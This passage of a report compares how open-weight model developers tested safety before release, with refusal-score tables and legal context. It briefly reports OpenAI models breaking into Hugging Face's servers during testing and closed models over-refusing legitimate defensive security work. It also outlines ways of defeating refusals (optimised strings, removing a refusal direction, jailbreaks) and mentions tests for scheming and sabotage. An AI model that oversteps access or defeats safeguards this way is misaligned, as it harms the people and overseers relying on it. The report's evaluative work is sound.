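One of the framework's main precautions for a model that reaches a critical level is stronger security against theft of its weights, which would be pointless if Google then published them. Applied consistently, the framework should rule out publishing most such models.

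Google's reported Gemma results came from its own tests, and it is unclear whether any outsider tested a Gemma model before release. In early 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no published test of harmful fine-tuning on a frontier open-weight model except OpenAI's. This suggests that neither Google nor Mistral had published one, though Casper and colleagues might not have counted Gemma as a frontier model.

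### Mistral's releases before Large 4

Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 2 on 24 July 2024, a day after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. The entry in Microsoft's model catalogue, *Mistral Large (2407)*, lists safety evaluations and known limitations as information the provider has not supplied. Microsoft put its own content filter around the version it hosted, but anyone who downloaded the weights had to arrange their own.

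MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, later tested the November 2024 update. Its *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* gives the model an overall safety rating of "Very Good" in French. As the title indicates, a filter checked the model's answers, so the rating doesn't apply to the weights alone.

Mistral Large 3 came out on 2 December 2025, with 675 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence. Mistral (2025) called it its most capable model to date and said that open release "puts AI in people's hands". The model card describes the model's languages, vision and tool use. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found no technical paper and no information about the training data. It said the card mainly covers how to run the model, but its link to the card leads to a different company's model, so this description may be unreliable.

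Mistral changed little with its 2026 models. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* lists the training data collection method as undisclosed. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, says in its analysis *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card* that Mistral's own card for the model assigns responsibility for safety to the companies that deploy it.

The table compares model cards that Google and Mistral published four months apart. It also uses NVIDIA's card and the machine-written summary for Gemma, and the European index for Mistral.

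| Item | Gemma 4 31B, April 2026 | Mistral Large 3, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 31 billion | 675 billion, of which 41 billion are active at a time |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Filtering of training data | For child sexual abuse material, sensitive data, quality and safety | Nothing published |
| Content-safety tests | Automated and human, with filters off | Nothing published |
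| Result | Fewer policy violations than Gemma 3 | Nothing published |
| Technical report | Linked from the card | None found |

Mistral may have run tests that it didn't write up, but a company deciding whether to build a product on Large 3 would have had to start its own safety assessment almost from scratch.

### Mistral's framework and its European duties

Mistral still had no safety framework in December 2025, ten months after the deadline it accepted at the Seoul summit, and it appears not to have published one since.

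By late 2026, Mistral probably also had a legal duty to test, because Large 4 seems to exceed the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Mistral has not published a figure, but Mistral says it used 3,800 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell chips. Training took about two months, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Each chip can perform roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at a common level of precision. If the chips averaged 35% of that speed, an assumed but ordinary rate, the total is:

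3,800 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × (5.2 × 10⁶ seconds) × 0.35 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵

Any average above about 20% would put Large 4 over the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Gemma 4 31B is probably below it. Assuming the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, Google would have had to train it on about 54 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, and it trained the largest Gemma 3 on 14 trillion. So European law probably required tests of Mistral's newest open model but not of Google's, though Google had published more safety results.

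As a signatory of the Code, Mistral should have assessed Large 4 before putting it on the market. *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes these assessments as the focus of the safety chapter. Developers send their risk reports to the European Commission's AI Office and have to publish a summary only where it is needed to manage the risks, so Mistral could have met this duty without publishing anything. It doesn't appear to have published a risk report for Large 4.

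Google has published at least one document that the Act requires, a summary of the content used to train Gemma 4. AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026), an assessment by a research group in Dublin, scores the summary about 89% for transparency and 66% for usefulness. Google last updated the summary on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

### How Mistral tested Large 4

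Mistral opened a hosted preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. It said that security companies, vetted partners and state authorities would red-team the model in the meantime and would get a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities".

This was a substantial precaution, because testers working with reduced moderation get closer than ordinary preview users to what an attacker with the weights could do. But Mistral didn't say that anyone would retrain the model for harm. It also didn't name the state authorities or say what finding would make it withhold the weights.

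Franzen reports that Mistral also planned to use the three-week preview to continue reinforcement learning and adjust the final version. The weights came out on 29 October, two days after the date Franzen had reported. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, attributes higher scores in coding and cyber defence to the extra training. On one coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, the score rose from 28% to 41%. The published model was therefore stronger than the one testers first received, and it is unclear how much testing they did on the final version.

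In the release announcement, Mistral says that security companies evaluated how well the model could reproduce and fix software flaws. Booz Allen, an American consultancy, reported that the model matched other leading models at detecting flaws in source code. This result is useful to customers, but it doesn't measure how much the model would help an attacker. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) reported the day after the release that the French security company Orange Cyberdefense intended to test the model in depth.

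#### The refusal score

Mistral also published a refusal test, which makes a rare direct comparison with Gemma possible. Using the hacking requests from three public test sets, it measured how often open-weight models refused:

| Model | Harmful hacking requests refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84% |
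| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% |

By this measure, Mistral had built stronger refusals than Google. But Mistral ran the test itself, and the result applies only to the model as published, not to retrained versions.

Large 4 refused 97% of openly malicious requests, but its main selling point is a skill that attackers can also use. In the preview, it scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing a real flaw in open-source software and then repairing it. Mistral points out that leading closed models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused. Defenders routinely reproduce flaws, but doing so is also often the first step of an attack. A model that will do this for defenders can be misled by an attacker who claims to be one, and the 97% refusal rate is little evidence of how often Large 4 would refuse such an attacker.

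A better argument for Mistral would have been that releasing Large 4 added little to the risk from models already available. Large 4 scored 51% on Artificial Analysis's index of hacking ability, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, whose weights were already public, scored 57%. These scores also undercut the claim by Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, that Large 4 was the best open-weight model for cybersecurity (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

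### Why Mistral leaves safeguards to its users

Mistral has long expected others to add safeguards. When it released the chat version of its first model, Mistral 7B, in 2023, it wrote in the model card that the model had no moderation mechanisms and invited the community to help develop them. More recently, the company released Shieldstral, an open moderation model that lets developers write their own content rules in plain language, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral dévoile un modèle ouvert pour contrôler les contenus générés par l'IA*.

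Mistral argues that closed models can refuse legitimate cybersecurity defence work because some of it resembles an attack, and that organisations should be able to run the model under their own policies. Nolan gives a supporting example. After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during testing in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff asked Anthropic's models for help with the response. Those models refused much of the work, and the team switched to an open-weight model from Z.AI.

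Stock also argues that businesses need a model that nobody can take away. In June 2026 a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks. Stock told Nolan that once weights are public, "it's impossible to cut off access". This benefits users such as hospitals and banks, but it also means that nobody can cut off criminals' access.

These are good reasons to let customers choose their own filters, but they don't explain why Mistral published so few test results, which customers would need to choose well. A small company deploying Large 3 is also much less able than Mistral to test whether the model could help someone make a weapon. And someone who downloads a model to misuse it won't add safeguards.

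### Does lower ability justify lighter testing?

Google can justify streamlined testing of Gemma only if thorough tests show that Gemini, a much stronger model, stays below a dangerous level, because Gemma then very probably does too. If Gemini reaches that level, Gemma may or may not have reached it, so Google has to test Gemma separately. Google found that Gemini 2.5 might already lower some barriers, which suggests that this shortcut was becoming less useful by 2025.

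The comparison between Gemma and the stronger Gemini is also only as reliable as the tests of Gemini. If Google tested Gemini only in the form users get, the results wouldn't cover what someone could do by retraining Gemma. A model that is weaker overall can still be better at one dangerous skill, such as laboratory troubleshooting, where gpt-oss stood out among open-weight models.

Small models are easier to misuse in that more people can run and retrain them. The smallest versions of Gemma 4 run on phones and laptops, while few people have the hardware to run Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. Developers therefore have a reason to test small models for harms that need many users and little expertise, such as producing abusive images or text. Google's content tests cover some of these harms.

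Mistral can reasonably defend some of its early releases on the grounds that the models were less capable. Large 2 had 123 billion parameters, and Meta had just found no significant uplift from the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. That defence doesn't work for Large 4, which Mistral itself ranked among the world's five best models on the hacking index when it previewed the model.

Mistral's Large 3 trailed the best closed models, but it used 41 billion parameters at a time, more than any Gemma model has in total. Google's multiple-choice test of weapons knowledge costs little to run, but Mistral published no equivalent for Large 3.

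## What did Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM, the Allen Institute and Thinking Machines do?

Of these five developers, only Thinking Machines has reported testing an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) mostly tested whether their models would produce harmful content. IBM also had an outside auditor certify how it manages its AI work, and Ai2 publishes the data and code behind its models. These steps are useful, but they don't measure what an attacker could do with the weights.

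### Microsoft's Phi models

Phi is Microsoft's family of small open-weight models, some of which can run on a phone. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes the "break-fix" cycle Microsoft used to make the third generation safer. The developers assembled safety examples and trained the model to prefer the better of two answers. They ran standard safety tests, and Microsoft's AI Red Team attacked the model. The developers then used the weaknesses this exposed to improve the training data, and repeated the cycle several times.

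Microsoft's paper lists 17 contributors from the red team and 12 from the team that built the model. Haider and colleagues found that the cycle significantly reduced harmful content in a range of scenarios, but they warn that Phi-3 still has the same basic limitations as other language models and that users may need to add safeguards.

Microsoft's technical report on Phi-4, from December 2024, describes how a red team tested the model with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), encoded requests and attacks spread over several messages. The team also generated nonsense strings that got a Phi-3 model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, but the strings didn't work on Phi-4. Microsoft said further red-teaming was needed to cover more kinds of harm.

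Repeated testing is better than a single round because the red team can check whether each repair worked. But the repairs are mostly refusal training, which takes especially little compute to undo in models as small as Phi.

### Microsoft's two withdrawals

Microsoft has also withdrawn two open releases, WizardLM-2 because a team missed a required test for toxic output and VibeVoice because people misused it.

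Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. According to Android Authority, the team apologised the next day, explaining that it had not released a model for months and didn't know the new release process.

The missed test was part of a formal approval process. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication, according to an employee quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). But the researchers could evidently upload the weights without that approval. A technical lock on uploads might have prevented the mistake more reliably than a rule staff had to remember.

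Copies of WizardLM-2 remained available after Microsoft withdrew it. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, the hosting company that published *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, also kept offering it to customers. The WizardLM team had promised to finish the test quickly, but Microsoft does not appear to have published a result or restored the model.

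The mistake probably did little harm. WizardLM-2 was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, whose weights Mistral had already published, so most of its abilities were available anyway.

VibeVoice turns a script into as much as 90 minutes of speech, with up to four speakers. Microsoft published it on 25 August 2025 with an audible notice that the speech was artificial, a hidden watermark, and a ban on impersonation and disinformation, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unveils VibeVoice for Longer Conversational AI Audio*. Eleven days later, Microsoft announced that people had used VibeVoice in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" and withdrew the code, but didn't describe the misuse.

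Microsoft only partly withdrew VibeVoice. Microsoft (2025) at first disabled the whole repository "until we are confident", according to a third-party copy of the page. The current notice, in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), covers only the text-to-speech code. The same page still links to the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so anyone who kept the code can still run that model.

More safety testing might not have changed much, because the danger came from the realistic speech VibeVoice was built to produce, which is useful to both podcasters and impersonators. Microsoft warns on its page that people can use synthetic voices for fraud and disinformation.

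In December 2025 Microsoft released a smaller speech model with a more useful restriction. To reduce the risk of deepfakes, it supplied the voices in a prepared format and asked anyone who wanted a custom voice to contact the team. An impersonator who wanted a particular person's voice would first have to replace what Microsoft left out, whereas a watermark is already in the model's output and a user can try to remove it.

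Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central process for checking, before release, that teams have dealt with the risks. The WizardLM-2 researchers bypassed the approval process then in place. VibeVoice may have gone through review properly. If so, the reviewers misjudged either how people would use the model or how well the safeguards would work.

### NVIDIA's tests of Nemotron

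NVIDIA publishes open-weight models under the name Nemotron, including Nemotron-4 340B, which it released in June 2024. According to the model card, NVIDIA tested the model's safety with Garak, a program that automatically sends a model many known attacks, and AEGIS, a test of harmful content. It also had people red-team the model.

NVIDIA's safety framework lists weapons and hacking among the risks to assess, but these tests mainly covered harmful content and security weaknesses, not dangerous abilities.

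For the Nemotron 3 generation, which began in December 2025, NVIDIA added a public dataset on the safety of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. An agent can do harm through its actions even if nothing it writes is offensive.

Some of the published safety scores for the largest of these models, Nemotron 3 Ultra, come from a competitor. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) includes Nemotron's results on FORTRESS, which tests models with disguised requests about weapons, terrorism and crime, and with harmless requests on similar subjects. Nemotron scored 77.6% on the harmful requests, better than most of the open-weight models in that comparison, and 90.5% on the harmless ones, which was near the bottom. It was fairly good at refusing harmful requests but sometimes refused legitimate ones too.

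### IBM and the value of a certificate

IBM's Granite models are mainly for businesses. The largest Granite 4.0 model, from October 2025, has 32 billion parameters, of which 9 billion are active at a time. IBM promoted the family as the first open models certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

To certify a company, an auditor checks whether it has assigned responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and effects, keeps records and corrects problems. The standard doesn't require a biology test or set a level of ability at which a company must withhold a model, so in principle a company could follow its procedures faithfully and still publish a dangerous one.

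Certification is more relevant to failures like WizardLM-2, where the company had a suitable rule but its staff missed it. An auditor can ask for proof that teams complete the required tests and that someone checks before publication. But auditors examine only a sample of a company's work, so a certificate makes such mistakes less likely without ruling them out.

IBM also signs the Granite 4.0 files cryptographically, so anyone who downloads them can check that they are the files IBM published and that an attacker has not altered them. The signature does not stop people from altering their own copy.

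IBM's main safety product is Granite Guardian, a family of models that check prompts and answers for problems such as violence, sexual content, bias and attempted jailbreaks. They also flag answers that the supplied documents don't support. In a December 2024 paper, IBM reported a score of 0.871 for detecting harmful content, which means the models rate a random harmful example as riskier than a random harmless one about 87% of the time.

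IBM's bug bounty, run with the security company HackerOne, offers up to $100,000 for finding ways to defeat Granite's safeguards. This gives outsiders a reason to look for failures that IBM's staff missed. But a bounty on a model that has already been published cannot affect that model's release, and this one rewards people for breaking refusals rather than for finding dangerous abilities.

IBM's precautions mainly concern its management process and harmful content. They don't establish how much Granite would help someone plan a biological attack or break into a network. The risk is probably low for now, since Granite is small and much stronger open-weight models are available, but IBM would have to test the model's abilities to show this.

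### What open data lets outsiders check

Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes the weights of its OLMo models along with the training data, code and intermediate versions from the training run. Few other developers release nearly as much.

In November 2024, Ai2 used six public safety tests on OLMo 2. They measured whether the model refused harmful requests, resisted jailbreaks, and wrongly refused harmless requests. Like Meta, Ai2 also publishes base versions that have had no refusal training.

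Open training data allows checks that scores cannot replace. Outsiders can search the data for dangerous documents, or for test questions that might have inflated the scores. With enough computing power, they can also retrain the model without part of the data and measure the difference. In April 2025 Ai2 released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in the training data that match the model's answers word for word.

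But finding a document in the data doesn't prove that the model can use it. A capable model may also be able to work out what the developer removed, as Thinking Machines notes when discussing its own interest in data filtering. Ability tests are therefore still necessary when the data is public.

Open weights also help outsiders study safeguards, and Thinking Machines cites three findings from such research. Attackers can defeat refusals with specially optimised strings of text. They can also do so by removing a single direction in the model's internal activity. The third finding is that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. These findings make built-in safeguards look weaker, but developers are better off knowing about them.

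### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published the weights of Inkling, its first model, on 15 July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time. The company presented it as a good model to customise and acknowledged that stronger ones were available (Thinking Machines, *Inkling*, 2026).

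The company trained it on 45 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about

6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

operations, just over the level at which the European AI Act presumes systemic risk and requires testing. The testing was therefore probably less voluntary than the company's absence from the industry agreements suggests, although the Act doesn't specify a fine-tuning test.

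Inkling-Small, which followed on 30 July, is better evidence that Thinking Machines tested voluntarily. It has 12 billion active parameters, so the company would have had to train it on about 139 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold. The company says it evaluated both models with in-house tests, outside testers and a fine-tuning study.

#### In-house and outside tests

Thinking Machines divided its in-house tests into three tracks:

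- Dangerous fields: what the models know about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they can apply it in realistic settings.
- General misuse: direct requests for harmful content, and harmful tasks that the model would carry out with tools.
- Images and sound: harmful requests paired with harmless ones that look similar, in 17 languages and in text, image and audio form.

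The third track makes sense for a model that accepts images and sound, because someone might get around its refusals by speaking a harmful request or putting it in a picture. The company reports that both models' results were in line with those of other open-weight models in all three tracks.

Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling:

| Tester | What it examined |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | Violations of the company's rules for the model's behaviour |
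| Handshake AI | Conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage, and whether the model recognises that it is being tested |

Thinking Machines' model card combines the results of in-house and outside testing. The company has not published each tester's findings separately, so readers can't tell how much FAR.AI could get the model to do, or whether any tester disagreed with the release. The card describes Inkling as "materially below frontier capabilities" in the areas relevant to loss of control, such as strategic deception and sabotage. The main remaining weakness was that Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests that were indirect or framed as role play. The company recommends that businesses add a filter such as Llama Guard.

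#### The fine-tuning study

Thinking Machines also tested versions of its models with refusals suppressed, to estimate their underlying abilities in weapons and hacking. It credits OpenAI with the framework for this kind of study.

This was the most relevant test for an open-weight release, and Thinking Machines has published very little about it. The company gives no scores, training budget or human baseline, and doesn't say whether it trained the models in biology or hacking as well as suppressing their refusals. OpenAI got most of its gains in biology from the simplest steps, so even a basic version of the test would be informative. But outsiders can't check the conclusion about Inkling against published scores, as they can with OpenAI's, so they have to take it largely on trust.

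The programmer Simon Willison (2026) also found Thinking Machines' model card for Inkling much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies. The company has been much more open with its weights than with its data. Willison found almost nothing of interest in its separate document on training data. AIAL's *Inkling* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab, scores the general information in the company's public training-data summary at 46% for clarity and 100% for consistency.

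#### What the refusal scores show

The model cards for Inkling and Inkling-Small do give numbers for refusals, which the table below combines. The numbers for MiniMax M2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, come from Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). StrongREJECT is another public test of harmful requests. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | FORTRESS, harmful requests | FORTRESS, harmless requests | StrongREJECT |
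|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Inkling-Small | 71.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 86.3% | 90.1% | 99.4% |
| GLM 5.2 | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |

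Most of these models have similar StrongREJECT scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Inkling on that test but scored less than half as high as Inkling on the harmful FORTRESS requests. A developer that published only its StrongREJECT score could make almost any of these models look equally safe.

Inkling did well on FORTRESS for an open-weight model, refusing harmful requests fairly reliably while making few mistakes on harmless ones. Claude Fable 5, which refused more strictly, did far better on harmful requests but scored only 55.1% on harmless ones.

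#### Was the conclusion justified?

Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. Besides the model's raw ability, the company says it considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

The general ability scores support this conclusion. GLM 5.2, whose weights were already public, scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of working through a computer's command line, while Inkling scored 63.8%. Thinking Machines had used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in its final training phase, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). An attacker who wanted a strong coding model had better choices than Inkling. This is only indirect evidence about Inkling's ability in biology, because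 a model can be stronger there than its general scores suggest.

The decision to release Inkling-Small needed more explanation than the company gave. The model's compressed version runs on one NVIDIA B300 chip, while Inkling's needs four. Inkling-Small also beat Inkling on several coding tests and had a lower FORTRESS score on harmful requests. It was therefore easier to run and somewhat easier to misuse, and the company had said it would consider differences of this kind. Yet the safety section of its model card repeats Inkling's almost word for word.

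Thinking Machines previewed Inkling-Small on 15 July and said it would publish the weights after testing. It released them 15 days later. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) says the company trained the preview version for another two weeks to improve its coding. Unless that training began well before 15 July, the company had very little time to test the finished model.

#### The second generation

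Thinking Machines was more cautious with Inkling 2 Small, which it launched on 5 November 2026 as a hosted model. It promised in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) to publish the weights the following week, "after the completion of external safety testing and red-teaming". In the meantime, customers could fine-tune the model on the company's servers but could not download the result. Like Z.AI with GLM-5.3, the company explicitly tied the wait to safety work.

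Thinking Machines had good reason to be more careful with Inkling 2 Small, because a finding that Inkling-Small was safe to publish is weak evidence about a much stronger model. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives the new model 31 on a general index of ability, 18 points above Inkling-Small, and reports that publishing the weights would make it the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China. On one test of automating office tasks, the score rose from 5% to 46%.

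Thinking Machines named the week of publication before the outside testers had finished, which suggests that it expected them to find nothing serious. It had let programmers use early versions under the name Fledge-Alpha to see how well the model coded. They had only hosted access, which the company could have withdrawn.

Inkling 2 Mini came out on 20 November, with about 26 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) presents it as a model for people's own computers, so refusals that withstand casual tampering would matter more in it than in Inkling.

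## What did Chinese developers promise, and what did they do before release?

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax, promised in December 2024 to test their models before release. They then published few safety results for their open-weight models, some of them weeks or months after releasing the weights. Moonshot was not among the seventeen, but in October 2026 it took one of the more substantial precautions of any open-weight developer by removing hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and measuring the effect.

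### What the companies signed

Zhipu, now called Z.AI, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Seoul commitments in May 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, joined in February 2025. MLex (2025) reported this three days before the Paris summit, where safety frameworks were due. METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks includes neither Zhipu nor MiniMax.

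China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, organised the separate Chinese pledge, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Its signatories include Huawei, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and a ByteDance subsidiary. The English version lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu".

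The signatories promise to have red-teaming experts "rigorously test AI models prior to their release or update". They also promise to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", without specifying which measures are appropriate. This still goes slightly further than the Seoul commitments, which don't mention open releases.

The Chinese pledge covers most of the same topics as the Seoul commitments, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as closely mirroring them. However, it omits Seoul's most demanding promise, to withhold a model whose risk stays above a set threshold. The Chinese signatories agreed to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but the pledge states no consequence if a model exceeds one. For large models, it gives priority to testing general reasoning and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law, so a company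 could test all of these thoroughly without checking whether its model would help someone build a weapon.

Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show it was not overregulating AI. But he thinks the ministry's backing gives the pledge more weight than a purely private promise. Recommendations and a pledge from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

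China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is more sceptical and calls the pledge an example of "imagined convergence" with Western concerns. Part of the difficulty is that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a company can promise *anquan* testing and mean protection against data leaks or forbidden content.

Chinese institutions addressed some of this in July 2025 with a new commitments framework, launched at a conference in Shanghai. The framework added commitments to cooperate internationally and prevent frontier risks, and its organisers promised to support it through disclosure and testing, according to 汪 (2025). DeepSeek and other signatories also reported that month on how they had carried out the original pledge.

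#### A framework with red lines

The same month, Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which they have since updated to version 2.0. Unlike the industry pledge, the framework sets thresholds. Each danger has a yellow line, which is an early warning, and a red line, which marks intolerable risk. Developers can deploy a model below the yellow line with routine monitoring. If a model falls between the two lines, developers should strengthen the safeguards and control who can use it. If it crosses the red line, they should suspend development or deployment.

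The middle level is difficult to apply to open weights, because a developer can't control who uses them. A developer that took the framework seriously would therefore have to treat many yellow results as a reason to keep the weights private. In 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the laboratory's account of its first tests, found that no model had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most of them had crossed the yellow line in biology and chemistry. Several of those models were already open-weight.

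The framework is advice, and no law requires a Chinese developer to adopt it.

### What Chinese law requires

China's main compulsory rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. Developers of publicly available chatbots and image generators must register them with the government, and had registered 302 systems by the end of 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Concordia compares the process to a licensing regime. The required tests cover content, discrimination and other domestic issues.

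A technical standard from February 2024, TC260-003, shows what these tests involve. It lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discriminates or infringes other people's rights. The company must ask the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The standard says companies should watch for dangers from malicious software and biological and chemical weapons, but it doesn't require tests of a model's abilities in these areas.

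These rules bind anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in China, including through an API. They exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering such a service. A developer that only uploads weights to a site such as Hugging Face is therefore probably exempt, although the rules don't discuss downloads directly.

The exemption makes less difference in practice because DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.AI and MiniMax also run public services in China, so they have to test the content those services produce. Under the 2024 standard, companies building a public service on someone else's model were to use a registered one, which gave developers a commercial reason to register. But the tests apply to the service with its filters on, so they don't establish what someone could do with the weights.

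In October 2026, China published draft export controls that might affect downloads more directly. They would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Weights on a public website are available abroad immediately, so publishing them could count as an export. It is unclear whether the final rules will treat a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills as a restricted tool.

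### What the developers published, and when

The table gives the safety results that the five developers published for some of their main open-weight releases. Any of them may have done further testing in private.

| Model | Weights published | Safety results | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 (Alibaba) | June 2024 | Harmful answers in four categories | Release day |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | Harmful content, bias and jailbreaks | September 2025 |
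| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | None in the technical report | – |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | None in the technical report | – |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 11 July 2025 | Harmful content and jailbreaks | Later in July 2025 |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.AI) | 28 July 2025 | Multiple-choice safety questions | August 2025 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | By 5 November 2026 | Exploit test, with and without data removal | 23 October 2026 |

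#### DeepSeek

DeepSeek published R1 about a month after promising to red-team its models before release. The accompanying paper mentions training for harmlessness but reports no safety test. Its only related figures concern refusals caused by safety training. R1 answered 63.7% of questions correctly on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, and DeepSeek says it would have scored over 70% if safety training had not made it refuse some of them.

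The safety evaluation appeared almost eight months later, with the version of the paper that *Nature* published on 17 September 2025. DeepSeek had used public safety tests and its own questions, tried the model in many languages, and attacked it with jailbreaks. It rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of GPT-4o. The rating rose to "superior" with DeepSeek's risk control system added. But that system screens conversations on DeepSeek's own platform, so the higher rating doesn't apply to the weights.

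DeepSeek's *Nature* paper acknowledges that jailbreaks can get R1 to produce dangerous content such as plans for making explosives, that better reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that fine-tuning can undo the model's protections. These risks are the main reasons for testing an open-weight model before release, but people had been downloading R1 since January by the time DeepSeek published the paper.

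At least some of the testing also took place after release, since the evaluation compares R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic launched five weeks after the R1 weights came out. Peer review may partly explain why the *Nature* paper has a safety section. Gibney (2025), in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper*, reports that the team added information about the model's safety in response to reviewers, which would mean that outside pressure led DeepSeek to disclose more than its own promise had.

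DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2, released in December 2025 after the journal publication, again contains no safety results. DeepSeek first publicly set out conditions for withholding weights in December 2026.

#### Alibaba and MiniMax

Alibaba reported more about safety before it signed the Chinese pledge than it did for its best-known release afterwards. When it published Qwen2 in June 2024, it reported the share of harmful answers to requests about crime, fraud, pornography and invasion of privacy, in several languages. The largest model gave harmful answers to none of the requests about crime and about 23% of those about pornography, similar to GPT-4. These tests measured only refusals, but they gave customers some basis for comparison.

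The technical report for Qwen3, from spring 2025, has no equivalent. In September 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a family of filters that classify prompts and answers as safe, unsafe or controversial. They help companies that build products on Qwen, but they came out five months after the model.

MiniMax had signed both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments before it published the weights of M1 in June 2025. M1's technical report covers mathematics, coding and tool use but includes no safety results.

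#### Z.AI and Moonshot

Z.AI published its report on GLM-4.5 less than two weeks after releasing the weights. It tested safety with SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as ethics, illegal activity and mental health. A model scores well by recognising the safest option, so it could get a high score and still help with a harmful request, or have dangerous abilities the test doesn't cover.

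In 2026, Z.AI finished its safety evaluations of GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. This improved on its earlier practice, but the company had not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

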